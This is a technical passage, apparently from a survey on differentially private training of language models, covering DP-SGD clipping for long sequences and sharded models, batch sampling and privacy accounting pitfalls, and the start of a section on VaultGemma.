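The memory saving matches the theory, but the evidence for better accuracy is weaker. It comes from two small models of the same family, and El Mais and colleagues do not test why tying should hurt. As their main control, they trained both versions without privacy to rule out the possibility that the extra 38.6 million parameters explain the gain. In both models, the tied and separate versions had the same average accuracy and the same variation across five runs, to two decimal places. Two versions that really trained differently would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the separation may not have taken full effect in those runs. The paper's text and table also disagree about the results at two other privacy budgets, ε = 1 and ε = 5. For ε = 1, accuracy improves from 79.1% to 84.2% in the text but from 79.4% to 82.3% in the table. The separate version is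 more accurate in every case, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

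## Clipping with long sequences and models split across devices

Exact clipping takes little memory and computation when texts are short and the whole model fits on one GPU. With texts of several thousand tokens, both ghost clipping and explicit gradients need a lot of memory and arithmetic. For such texts, a recent method estimates each gradient's length and adds a little more noise to cover the error. When a model is too large for one GPU, pieces of a single example's gradient may be on different GPUs, so no GPU can compute the gradient's length alone. Some developers clip each piece separately, which changes the update, and others reorganise the computation so that exact clipping still works.

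### Estimating lengths with random directions

For a text of 4,096 tokens and the same linear layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the explicit gradient has 16.8 million entries, and ghost clipping's two matrices have 33.6 million. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) introduces DP-SGD-RC, which avoids both by estimating each gradient's length with Hutchinson's method, a statistical technique from 1989.

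As before, let A hold the layer's inputs at each token and G the output gradients, so that the example's weight gradient is M = GᵀA. The program draws a vector p of r independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes pᵀM. This vector has only d entries, but on average its squared length equals that of the whole gradient:

E‖pᵀM‖² = Σⱼ E(Σᵢ pᵢMᵢⱼ)² = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ² = ‖M‖²

Expanding the inner square gives terms with pᵢ², which average 1, and terms with products of two different entries of p, which average 0. The program can compute pᵀM without forming M, because pᵀM = (Gp)ᵀA. It first computes Gp, which has one number per token, and then sums the tokens' inputs weighted by those numbers.

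The two-token example from the ghost clipping calculation had inputs (1, 2) and (0, 1), output gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a squared length of 11. Suppose the entries of p are random signs. With p = (1, 1), the token weights are 1 and 2, the weighted sum of the inputs is (1, 4), and the estimate is 17. With p = (1, −1), the weights are 1 and 0, the sum is (1, 2), and the estimate is 5. The other two choices of signs give the same two estimates, so the average is 11, which matches the true squared length.

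A single direction gives a poor estimate, so Ullah and colleagues average over k = 32 of them, with normally distributed entries instead of signs. For the large layer and 4,096 tokens, the costs per example are:

| Method | Numbers stored | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit gradient | 16.8 million | 69 billion |
| Ghost clipping | 33.6 million | 172 billion |
| 32 random directions | 0.2 million | 1.3 billion |

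The random directions add another 0.26 million numbers, which all examples in the batch share. This method scales linearly with the length of the text, whereas ghost clipping scales quadratically.

An earlier method, DP-SGD-JL (Bu et al., 2021), also used random directions. It draws each direction in the space of all the model's parameters and measures how fast an example's loss changes along it. That rate is the inner product of the direction with the example's gradient, and software can compute it during a forward pass without forming the gradient. This needs no special code for each type of layer, but every direction requires its own forward pass. Ullah and colleagues point out that DP-SGD-JL needs k + 1 forward passes and one backward pass for k directions, while their method, DP-SGD-RC, needs one forward pass and two backward passes for any k. If a backward pass takes as much computation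 as two forward passes, 32 directions take the equivalent of 35 forward passes with DP-SGD-JL and about 5 with DP-SGD-RC.

### Covering the error with noise

As with tied weights, underestimating a gradient's length weakens privacy, while overestimating it only wastes some signal. In the two-token example, the true length is √11, about 3.32. With a threshold of C = 1, a squared-length estimate of 17 shrinks the gradient to 0.80. An estimate of 5 shrinks it only to 1.48, so noise chosen to hide a contribution of length 1 is too small.

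With 32 directions the errors are much smaller. They are largest when the gradient's rows are all multiples of one vector. In that case, the estimate of the squared length has a standard deviation of 25% of the true value. About 1% of the time, the estimate is roughly half the true value or less, which leaves the clipped gradient about 40% or more over the threshold. Larger excesses are rarer but have no upper limit, so the program cannot cover them all by multiplying the noise by a fixed factor.

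Ullah and colleagues instead treat the excess as random and average over it. Its distribution depends on the example's gradient, which is private, so they replace it with a pessimistic distribution that is the same for all data. For each value x, they find the highest probability, over all possible gradients, that the estimate is at most x times the true squared length. The privacy accountant then computes each step's guarantee by averaging over this distribution, combines the steps as usual, and finds the noise multiplier that gives the desired ε. For wide layers, the pessimistic distribution includes underestimates at their worst-case rate and almost no overestimates to offset them, so the method always requires somewhat more noise. In an experiment at ε = 0.7 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise multiplier rose 7%, from 4.073 to 4.354.

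The theorem as printed swaps the formulas for underestimates and overestimates, so implementations of this accountant should follow the paper's proof instead. Using the printed formulas would give less noise than exact clipping requires. The multiplier of 4.354 is consistent with the proof.

### Results at 4,096 tokens

Ullah and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight language model from Meta, on texts of 4,096 tokens. The tasks were to classify BBC news articles, to summarise US legislation (BillSum) and to answer questions that draw on several documents (HotpotQA). ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three random seeds:

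| Task | No privacy | ε | Exact clipping | DP-SGD-RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, accuracy (%) | 95.20 ± 0.51 | 9 | 96.33 ± 0.59 | 96.40 ± 0.22 |
| | | 2 | 94.06 ± 0.12 | 95.60 ± 0.37 |
| BillSum, ROUGE-1 | 0.4928 ± 0.0027 | 9 | 0.4882 ± 0.0011 | 0.4864 ± 0.0013 |
| | | 2 | 0.4831 ± 0.0005 | 0.4796 ± 0.0018 |
| HotpotQA, exact match (%) | 61.06 ± 0.39 | 9 | 61.44 ± 0.05 | 61.42 ± 0.08 |
| | | 2 | 61.35 ± 0.03 | 61.31 ± 0.09 |

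On BBC and HotpotQA, private training mostly did as well as training without privacy, so the effect of 7% more noise is unlikely to show up on these tasks. On BillSum, which is more informative, DP-SGD-RC scored slightly lower at both budgets. At ε = 2 the gap of 0.0035 is about twice the larger standard deviation, so the drop may be real, but it is very small.

At ε = 0.7 the results are too noisy to rank the methods. On BBC, exact clipping reached 67.1 ± 5.3% (mean ± standard deviation), DP-SGD-RC reached 64.3 ± 6.8%, and a refined estimator called Hutch++ reached 70.6 ± 3.5%. Hutch++ computes the gradient's largest components directly and uses random directions only for the rest, which cut the error in the estimated lengths roughly tenfold. But it took nearly three times as long on the largest layer, and it needed the same noise multiplier because its privacy analysis assumes that an attacker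 knows the directly computed part. Ullah and colleagues suggest that noisy length estimates may help by acting as regularisation, but chance is an equally good explanation, given only three seeds and gaps this small relative to the spread.

The memory savings are clearer. With two examples per GPU, DP-SGD-RC reduced peak memory for the largest layer by 39%, or by 99% excluding the layer's inputs and output gradients, which both methods must store. The arithmetic for computing gradient norms fell by 98%. But Ullah and colleagues measured each layer separately, and the forward pass and two backward passes still require the same amount of computation, so a whole training run would save much less than 98% of the arithmetic. The method is of little use for short texts, where ghost clipping is already efficient and exact.

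### When one gradient spans several GPUs

Training with Adam, a common optimiser, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages, according to Bu and colleagues. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 128 GB before it processes any text, which is more than an 80 GB GPU can hold.

*Pipeline parallelism* solves this by placing consecutive groups of layers on different GPUs. Suppose the three layers from before, where the gradient has lengths 3, 4 and 12, are each on a different GPU. The total length is 13, so with C = 1 each GPU should divide its part by 13, but it can calculate only the length of its own part.

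He, Li and colleagues (2022) explain in *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* that each GPU can quickly send the others the length of its part of an example's gradient. Waiting for the total causes the delay, because a pipeline gets its speed from GPUs working on different examples at the same time. A GPU that has to wait must either keep its unclipped gradients and stop work, move them to the CPU and back, or recompute them later.

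He et al. avoided the wait by giving each GPU its own clipping threshold. Giving each layer its own threshold is called *layer-wise clipping*. Both are forms of *group-wise clipping*, which splits the parameters into groups and clips each group separately.

The earlier two-parameter example, with C = 1, shows what this does to the update. Suppose now that the two parameters belong to different layers, each with a threshold of 1/√2, about 0.71:

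| | Clipping the whole gradient | Clipping each layer |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −0.71) |
| Sum | (0.6, −0.2) | (0.71, 0) |

Clipping the whole gradient preserves its direction, but layer-wise clipping turned (3, 4) towards the diagonal. It also shortened (0, −1), which was already within the overall limit. The guarantee still holds because no example can contribute more than √(0.71² + 0.71²) = 1, the same limit as before. In general, the squares of the group thresholds must add up to C². The program then adds noise of the same size and reports the same ε.

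*On the accuracy and efficiency of group-wise clipping in differentially private optimization* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that layer-wise clipping sometimes cannot reproduce whole-gradient clipping, whatever thresholds one chooses. For example, a whole-gradient threshold of 4.5 shrinks the two-layer gradient (3, 4) to (2.7, 3.6) and leaves (4, 0) unchanged. With layer-wise clipping, the first layer's threshold would have to be at least 4 to leave the 4 unchanged, so it would not shrink the 3.

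### The effect on accuracy

Layer-wise clipping with fixed thresholds can lower accuracy by several percentage points. When He and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, layer-wise clipping reduced its accuracy from 73.9% to 67.8% at ε = 8. The drop was smaller, from 91.7% to 89.7%, when they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-base to classify film reviews. They tuned the thresholds and learning rates for both methods, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the gap.

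He and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in the layers' gradients during training. The gradients were short in every layer of the image classifier at first, but those near the input later grew much longer, so no fixed set of thresholds suited the whole run. They therefore adjusted the thresholds during training. At every step, the program counts the examples whose gradients fall within a layer's threshold, adds noise to the count, and raises or lowers the threshold to keep that share near a target. This uses 1 to 10% of the privacy budget. With adaptive thresholds, layer-wise clipping matched ordinary clipping on CIFAR-10. For GPT-2 writing restaurant descriptions at ε = 3, layer-wise clipping scored 61.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, and ordinary clipping scored 61.5.

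Bu, Liu and colleagues found little benefit from adaptive thresholds, but they used a different clipping rule. It scales every layer's gradient to nearly the same length, whatever its original length, so thresholds that no longer match the gradients may matter less. The effect of layer-wise clipping varied widely by task. For a large vision transformer on CIFAR-100 at ε = 2, accuracy was 89.6% when they clipped the whole gradient and 83.7% when they clipped each of the model's 147 layers separately. At ε = 8 the gap shrank to two points. For the largest GPT-2 they tested, layer-wise clipping scored 64.9 on the restaurant task, compared with 64.2 for ordinary clipping in an earlier paper.

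Clipping in a few groups loses less accuracy. With two groups of layers, the large vision transformer reached 88.9%, and the extra memory over training without privacy fell from 3.1 to 1.4 GB. Memory use falls because book-keeping can discard each group's saved output gradients as soon as it finishes that group.

The largest model in these experiments was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. He and colleagues added a small set of weights to it and trained them to summarise dialogues, with a separate clipping threshold for each GPU. At ε = 1 the model scored 41.3 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference summary. Without privacy, GPT-2-xl scored 39.4 and GPT-3 scored 45.9. A larger starting model can therefore more than make up for the losses from clipping and noise. There was no GPT-3 run with ordinary clipping, so it is unknown how much of GPT-3's remaining gap came from clipping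 each GPU separately.

### DP-ZeRO

The *Zero Redundancy Optimizer*, or ZeRO, divides a model's storage among GPUs, but each GPU runs its own examples through the whole network. Stage 1 divides the optimiser's state, stage 2 also divides the gradients, and stage 3 also divides the weights. When stage 3 reaches a layer, the GPUs send one another their shares of its weights, so each temporarily holds the whole layer. In the backward pass, they add up their gradients for the layer, and each keeps only its share of the sum.

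DP-ZeRO, which Bu and colleagues presented at MLSys in 2026, adds private training to this system. By default it uses layer-wise clipping. While a GPU has a whole layer in memory, it computes the length of each example's gradient for that layer, clips the gradients, sums them and adds noise before the GPUs combine their results. Communication between GPUs is the same as in ordinary training.

On a vision transformer with 1.8 billion parameters, DP-ZeRO reached 83% of the speed of ordinary training at stage 1 and 95 to 97% at stage 3. The relative speed improves because communication takes up a larger share of the time at stage 3, and private training requires no extra communication. Suppose ordinary training spends 6 units of time on arithmetic and private training spends 6.67, roughly the proportions in Bu and colleagues' cost model. Without communication, private training runs at 90% of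 the ordinary speed. If communication adds 6 units to both, private training runs at 95% of the ordinary speed, although both are slower than before.

For a model with 26 billion trainable parameters, DP-ZeRO kept more than 95% of the speed of ordinary training. The largest tests used up to 256 GPUs and 100 billion trainable parameters. The tests mainly measured system efficiency, and Bu and colleagues say their accuracy checks confirm that the optimiser behaves as intended. The tests show that a cluster can run private training at this size, but they did not measure how well a 100-billion-parameter model would perform afterwards. This is a significant gap, given how much layer-wise clipping has reduced accuracy on some tasks.

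Bu and colleagues also warn that clipping interferes with loss scaling, a common technique for training in 16-bit precision. To keep small gradients from rounding to zero, the software multiplies the loss by a large number such as 1,000 and later divides the gradient by the same number. Clipping between these steps removes the extra factor, so the division makes the gradient too small. With a clipping threshold of 1, a gradient of length 5 is scaled to 5,000, clipped to 1, and then divided down to 0.001. They recommend training without loss scaling, preferably in the bf16 number format, which covers a wider range.

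### Whether sharding rules out exact clipping

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. Its conclusion about sharding is much more pessimistic. It describes Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), PyTorch's counterpart of ZeRO stage 3, as "incompatible with per-example gradient clipping". Its DP-SGD baseline therefore kept a full copy of the model on every GPU. With Qwen2.5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, this required more than 80 GB per GPU, and training took six times as long as ordinary DPO.

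The trained model also performed poorly, ranking the preferred answer higher in 55% of test pairs, against 64% without privacy, even at the loose budget of ε = 16. But Jiang and colleagues took their settings from ordinary DPO, including a batch size of 64, and they report varying only the clipping threshold. DP-SGD usually needs far larger batches, so this result is weak evidence about how well it could perform.

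Their own method, PrivDPO, avoids per-example gradients. It protects only the person's choice between two answers and treats the prompt and both answers as public. Reversing the choice changes the gradient only along one known direction, so the program can hide the choice by multiplying each example's loss by a random number. At the start of training with ε = 1, this number is about 2.16 with probability 73% and −2.16 with probability 27%, which averages to 1. PrivDPO ranked 63.6% of test pairs correctly at ε = 1, and Jiang and colleagues ran it on models of up to 32 billion parameters. It is a good option when only the preferences are sensitive.

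The claim that FSDP rules out per-example clipping is too broad. PyTorch's *Enabling Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2) in Opacus* describes a version of ghost clipping that works with it:

1. In the forward pass, the GPUs gather each layer's weights in turn, and each GPU saves the layer's inputs for its own examples.
2. In a first backward pass, they gather each layer again. Each GPU computes the squared length of its examples' gradients for that layer and keeps one number per example.
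3. Each GPU adds up these numbers over all the layers and weights its examples' losses accordingly.
4. A second backward pass computes the clipped sum, and FSDP divides it among the GPUs as usual.
5. Each GPU adds noise to its share and updates its part of the weights.

FSDP spreads a model's weights and summed gradients over many GPUs, but each example stays on one GPU, which goes through every layer. That GPU can therefore compute the length of the example's whole gradient without combining results from other GPUs, and the clipping is exact. Software that stores complete per-example gradients and clips them at the end can't do this under FSDP, as Jiang and colleagues say, because FSDP has by then combined the gradients and divided them among the GPUs. Bu and colleagues describe a related software conflict. Private training libraries and ZeRO both attach code to the backward pass, and when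 a private library skips the ordinary gradient computation, it can also skip the code that makes the GPUs communicate.

PyTorch tested the method on Llama 3 8B with eight 80 GB GPUs and texts of up to 512 tokens. With a full copy of the model on every GPU, training 7.5 billion of the parameters ran out of memory even at one example per GPU. With FSDP2, the newer version of FSDP, each GPU could process eight examples. In a smaller test, with 5.1 billion trained parameters and accumulated batches of 64, FSDP2 was 1.65 times as fast as full copies. PyTorch did not time full fine-tuning without privacy. When it trained only a small set of added weights, ghost clipping with FSDP2 processed 21.2 examples per second, compared with 33.0 without privacy, a slowdown of about 1.6 times. The task was not DPO, so this figure is not directly comparable with the sixfold slowdown, but it suggests that much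 of that slowdown came from the implementation.

Opacus's FSDP2 support does not handle tied weights, so PyTorch froze the embedding layers in the Llama tests. A large logical batch also requires extra communication, because the GPUs combine their gradients after every backward pass. Processing k physical batches therefore takes 2k exchanges, where one would be enough. PyTorch notes that models of 10 to 100 billion parameters typically combine FSDP with tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers between GPUs. An example's gradient for one layer then spans several GPUs, and Opacus did not yet support that combination.

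### Training only a few parameters

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning avoids much of this overhead by freezing most of the model. LoRA, the best-known method, keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices. In PyTorch's test on Llama 3 8B, LoRA had 6.8 million trainable parameters, less than 0.1% of the model. In single precision, one example's gradient takes 27 MB instead of about 32 GB, so storing per-example gradients becomes practical again.

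Storing the gradients was also the fastest private option in that test. With a full copy of the model on each GPU, it ran at 34.2 examples per second, only 4% slower than training without privacy. Ghost clipping ran at 22.7 because its second backward pass still has to go through the frozen layers. LoRA also reduces the text length at which ghost clipping stops saving memory. For a thin matrix of 16 × 4,096 weights, that length is about 180 tokens, compared with about 2,900 for the large layer above.

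The GPUs also have far fewer gradients to exchange. Bu and colleagues estimate that this can cut traffic by a factor of up to 1,000, and they found that parameter-efficient fine-tuning was about twice as fast as full fine-tuning with DP-ZeRO. But the frozen weights still take up memory, and so do the intermediate values for each text, which grow with its length. PyTorch therefore recommends keeping a full copy of the model on each GPU for LoRA as long as memory allows, and using FSDP2 for full fine-tuning.

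## Sampling batches so that the privacy calculation holds

Exact clipping limits how much one example can change an update, but ε also depends on how the program picks the examples in each batch. The privacy accountant usually assumes a random draw that few data loaders perform. If the loader samples differently, the model trains normally and the accountant still reports an ε, but the true ε can be several times larger.

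### Why a random batch strengthens the guarantee

Suppose one noisy step has ε = 1 when Alice's record is certain to be in the batch (ignoring δ). Now let her record in only with probability q. With probability 1 − q the step runs without it, so her presence in the dataset can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most

1 − q + q × e¹

For q = 0.01 this is 1.017, and the step's ε falls from 1 to 0.017. Researchers call this reduction *privacy amplification by subsampling*. It holds only if nobody learns which examples were in the batch.

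*Poisson subsampling* lets each example into each batch independently with the same probability. Because the steps are independent, an accountant can analyse one of them and combine the results. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, used Google's open-source accounting library to compare it with other ways of forming batches. Their example is one pass over the data in 10,000 steps, with a noise multiplier of σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶:

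| How the program forms batches | ε |
|---|---|
| Fixed order that the attacker knows | about 10.997 |
| Shuffled once, then cut into equal batches | above 10.994 |
| Poisson subsampling | below 1.96 |

In the definition of differential privacy, ε = 10.997 lets the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 60,000, and ε = 1.96 by a factor of about 7. With a fixed order, the attacker knows which step used Alice's record and can ignore the rest. Her gradient shifts that step's sum by up to 1 (taking C = 1), which is easy to detect against noise with standard deviation 0.5. With Poisson subsampling, the attacker has to find a shift of 1 among 10,000 noisy sums, and the largest of 10,000 such noise values is typically about 1.9.

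### Why training code uses fixed batches

Poisson batches vary in size. If the expected size is 1,024, the standard deviation is about 32, so the number of examples changes at almost every step. JAX's compiler, XLA, has to recompile for each new size, and Google's TPU chips accept only fixed shapes. Splitting a batch evenly across chips also requires a size divisible by the number of chips.

The examples in a Poisson batch are scattered across the whole dataset, so reading them from disk is slow if the data do not fit in memory. Opacus supports Poisson subsampling but needs fast access to arbitrary examples.

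Most training code therefore shuffles the data and reads it in order, in batches of equal size. Many private training projects kept these shuffled batches but computed ε as if they had used Poisson subsampling. The practice dates to the original DP-SGD paper, in which Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled for efficiency and assumed independent draws for ease of analysis. *How to DP-fy ML* called it "common, though inaccurate" in 2023. Many large-scale implementations still use shuffled batches, according to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026).

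### How far the reported ε can be off

Shuffling gives almost no protection in the table, even though it also hides which step used Alice's record, because the other records can reveal where hers is. Suppose each clipped gradient is a single number, Alice's is +1, everyone else's is −1, and each batch has 100 records. Every batch then sums to −100 except Alice's, which sums to −98. If an empty record with a gradient of zero takes her place, that batch sums to −99. The attacker has to tell a run where one batch stands out by 2 from a run where one stands out by 1. The largest noise value is around 1.9, so a batch that stands out by 2 is often visible and one that stands out by 1 usually is not. Under Poisson subsampling, the other records enter independently of Alice's, so they carry no information about which steps used hers.

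Drawing a fresh random batch of fixed size at every step has a similar flaw. When Alice's record enters the batch, it replaces another, so the sum can change by 2 instead of 1. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) proves that this scheme needs exactly twice the noise of Poisson subsampling. The doubling matters because ε rises very steeply once σ is small. For 10,000 steps at a sampling rate of 0.001, with σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is 0.96 with Poisson subsampling and 15.26 with fixed-size draws.

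These mismatches occur in influential work. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, examined 101 settings from two papers. One was by De and colleagues (2022), who trained image classifiers and stated openly that they shuffled but reported ε for Poisson subsampling. The other was the ghost clipping paper by Li and colleagues, whose code used PyTorch's standard shuffling loader. Annamalai and colleagues simulated a simplified version of each run with worst-case gradients, ten million times, and measured how reliably an attacker could detect one record. This gives a lower bound on the true ε at 95% confidence. It was substantially above the reported value in about two-thirds of the settings. The table shows the largest gap for each dataset:

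| Paper and dataset | σ | Reported ε | True ε is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, MNLI | 0.73 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Li, Persona-Chat | 0.82 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| Li, QNLI | 0.87 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Li, SST-2 | 0.79 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| De, Places-365 | 1.00 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| De, CIFAR-10 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

The gap tends to be large when the noise is low and each pass has many small batches. The CIFAR-10 run had a lot of noise and only 11 batches per pass, and its reported ε was nearly right.

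A differential privacy guarantee covers the worst case, and for these runs the reported guarantee was false. The results don't show that someone could extract data from these models, though. When the attacker controlled only the target's gradient and all the others came from real data, the measured ε stayed below the reported one.

Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues add that the papers on mixed ghost clipping and book-keeping never mention Poisson subsampling, and that the mixed ghost clipping paper measured its reported speed-up with fixed batches. The clipping methods work with any sampler, so only the ε values and some of the timings are in doubt.

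Someone who has already trained with shuffled batches can report the ε for a fixed order as an upper bound, because shuffling never gives worse privacy than a fixed order. With a fixed order, E passes over the data at noise multiplier σ give exactly the same ε as a single noisy release at σ/√E. For the MNLI run, with 50 passes, this bound is about 87 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The true ε is therefore between 12.7 and 87, which is a weak guarantee.

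Better accounting could narrow that range, but it cannot help every run. In the example with σ = 0.5, the true ε for shuffling must already lie between 10.994 and 10.997. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, extended the lower bounds to several passes over the data and found that the best-known upper bounds for shuffling were often no better than those for a fixed order. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) derives worst-case limits for shuffled training, which also apply to Poisson subsampling up to constant factors. Much of the other accounting work in 2025 and 2026 has been on samplers that are nearly as convenient as shuffling but easier to analyse.

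### Poisson subsampling with fixed shapes

The most direct fix is to draw a true Poisson batch and process it in physical batches of fixed size, so that the program doesn't have to be recompiled when the number of sampled examples changes. The masked JAX version by Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues fills the last physical batch with surplus examples and sets their gradients to zero, so the sum is exactly the one assumed in the privacy calculation. With about 25,000 examples in the logical batch and 256 in each physical batch, the program computes at most 255 unnecessary gradients per update, or about 1%. Google's JAX-Privacy 1.0 also has tools for padding and splitting batches of varying size, as Balle and McKenna (2025) describe in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*.

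With masking, the number of physical batches can still vary. Some systems need a hard limit on the size of the whole logical batch, and *truncated Poisson subsampling* provides one. The program draws a Poisson batch, pads it with zero-weight examples if it is smaller than a cap B, and discards random examples if it is larger. Google used this approach for its private language model VaultGemma.

Padding is harmless, but discarding examples breaks the independence that the accountant relies on. Chua and colleagues cover this by adding to δ the term

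T × (1 + e^ε) × Ψ

where T is the number of steps and Ψ is the probability that one Poisson batch exceeds the cap. Take 10 million examples, a sampling rate of 0.001, 10,000 steps and ε = 5. The expected batch size is 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 100. A cap of 10,800 makes Ψ about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the extra δ is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. That is far below one divided by the number of examples, and only about 7% of the slots hold padding. Small batches are much less efficient. With an expected size of 100 and the same rate, number of steps and ε, the cap has to be nearly 190 to keep the extra δ that low, so almost half the slots are empty.

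*Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (Ganesh, 2025) reduces this waste. When a batch overflows, one record can displace another and shift the sum by two gradients. The analysis accounts for that shift instead of treating every overflow as a complete failure of privacy.

To avoid slow random reads, Chua and colleagues build all the batches before training. A distributed job randomly chooses which batches each example will join, then groups the examples by batch. They tested this method on predicting clicks for 46 million online adverts. At the same noise level, truncated Poisson subsampling was about as accurate as shuffling. They also compared the two at the same ε, using a lower bound on the noise that shuffling needs, so shuffling may have had too little noise for that ε. Shuffling was still less accurate at strict privacy budgets, though slightly more accurate at loose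 ones. Without privacy, Poisson subsampling was less accurate than shuffling, perhaps because it leaves out about 37% of the examples in a run as long as one pass over the data.

Random batch sizes also have to stay secret. This is usually easy on one company's servers, but in federated training, where many devices send in their contributions, the server can count the messages. In *Counting on Dummies*, Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026) add a random number of empty contributions to each batch, so the visible count reveals little. In their tests, a well-chosen distribution of dummies raised the privacy loss by less than 1% once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size, which is about 100 for a batch of 10,000. The dummies also help with truncation. For a given visible count, a removed record is replaced by a dummy instead of another person's data, so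 the sum changes by one gradient instead of two. At the same share of real examples per batch, this gave a significantly lower privacy loss than Ganesh's analysis.

The update can also leak the batch size. If the program divides the noisy sum by the actual number of examples, the size of the remaining noise reveals that number, so the divisor should be the expected batch size. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, argue that even the expected size leaks if it is computed from the size of the dataset. Adding one record to a dataset of N records changes the variance of the noise by a fraction of about 2/N, and an attacker who knows all the other gradients can measure that variance across the model's parameters. By a rough calculation, the change becomes visible when the number of parameters exceeds N²/2, or 50 million for a dataset of 10,000. This leak reveals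 the size of the dataset, not the contents of a record, and using a fixed divisor chosen in advance removes it.

### Balls-and-bins sampling

*Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps most of the convenience of shuffling. For each pass over the data, the program assigns every example to one of the T batches at random, independently of the others. Every example is used exactly once per pass, as with shuffling, but the batch sizes vary, and knowing which batches the other records are in no longer reveals which one Alice's is in.

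A shuffling loader can be turned into this sampler by changing where the batches end. After shuffling n examples, the program draws the size of the first batch from a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 1/T. For the second batch, the number of trials is the number of examples remaining and the probability is 1/(T − 1), and so on. Because the batch sizes vary, the program still has to pad the batches and usually cap their size.

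Its guarantee is never weaker than that of shuffling. It is stronger than that of Poisson subsampling at large ε, and was mostly stronger at practical values too in the settings tested on two advertising datasets. Accuracy was about the same for all three samplers at realistic noise levels.

The main drawback in 2024 was the accounting. Chua and colleagues estimated δ by random simulation, which gives an upper bound that holds only with high probability and becomes loose for δ below about 10⁻⁷. Later work has largely solved this problem. Researchers now study a more general scheme, *random allocation*, in which each example joins a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. Feldman and Shenfeld developed an efficient numerical accountant for it. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) and *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*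 (2026) continue that work. *Better Batches, Better Privacy* (2026) cites two 2026 studies in which fixing the number of times each example takes part consistently improved on Poisson subsampling. This is probably the easiest sampler to adopt for a new project that already has a shuffling pipeline.

### Correlated noise without subsampling

Some methods don't need random batches. They add noise at each step that partly cancels the noise from earlier steps, so less noise accumulates in the model. The best-known example is DP-FTRL, which developers have used in federated training, where random sampling is hard to carry out and to hide.

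In two steps of ordinary DP-SGD with independent noise values z₁ and z₂, each with variance 1, the model ends up with z₁ + z₂, which has variance 2. If the program instead adds z₂ − z₁/2 in the second step, the total is z₁/2 + z₂, with variance 1.25. But an attacker can undo the cancellation by adding half of the first noisy sum to the second. A record used in the first step then shows up twice, with sizes 1 and 1/2, for a combined length of √1.25. The program has to scale up all the noise by that factor, which brings the final variance to about 1.56. That is still 22% less than 2, and the calculation holds even if the attacker knows the order of the data.

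Correlated noise requires the program to store or regenerate earlier noise vectors, each with as many entries as the model has parameters. The privacy calculation also depends on how often each example is used and how far apart those uses are. *Better Batches, Better Privacy* studies how correlated noise can be combined with random batches for a further gain. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) explains that truncation is harder to analyse in some of these combinations because the number of examples available at each step is no longer fixed.

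### Checking a paper or a codebase

A reader can find most of these problems without running the training:

1. Compare the sampler in the training section with the one in the privacy section. If "Poisson" appears only in the privacy section, look at the code.
2. Find the data loader. A standard loader with shuffling switched on and a fixed batch size is not Poisson subsampling. With Opacus, check that the training loop uses the loader the library returns and not the original one.
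3. Look at the logged batch sizes before padding. For Poisson or balls-and-bins sampling with small batches relative to the dataset, they should vary by roughly the square root of their average.
4. Check how thorough any shuffling is. Some loaders shuffle only within a small buffer, and some code forms the batches first and then shuffles their order. In tests by Annamalai and colleagues at a reported ε of 0.1, full shuffling measured 0.09, a buffer holding a tenth of the data 0.29, and shuffling ready-made batches 1.00.
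5. If there is a maximum batch size, look for the extra δ term or an analysis that replaces it.
6. Check that the code divides the noisy sum by a constant and not by the number of examples it happened to draw.
7. Put σ, the sampling rate, the number of steps and δ into a standard accountant and see whether it returns the published ε. For a shuffled run, use the fixed-order formula with σ/√E instead.

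## Judging a privacy guarantee: VaultGemma and privacy audits

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. The stated guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google published the model's weights and most of its training settings, so outsiders can check part of the guarantee with simple arithmetic. They can also attack the model to see what it reveals.

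### The training run

Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 2,048 TPU v6e chips |
| Examples per core at a time | 4 |
| Accumulation steps per update | 64 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Sequence length | 1,024 tokens |
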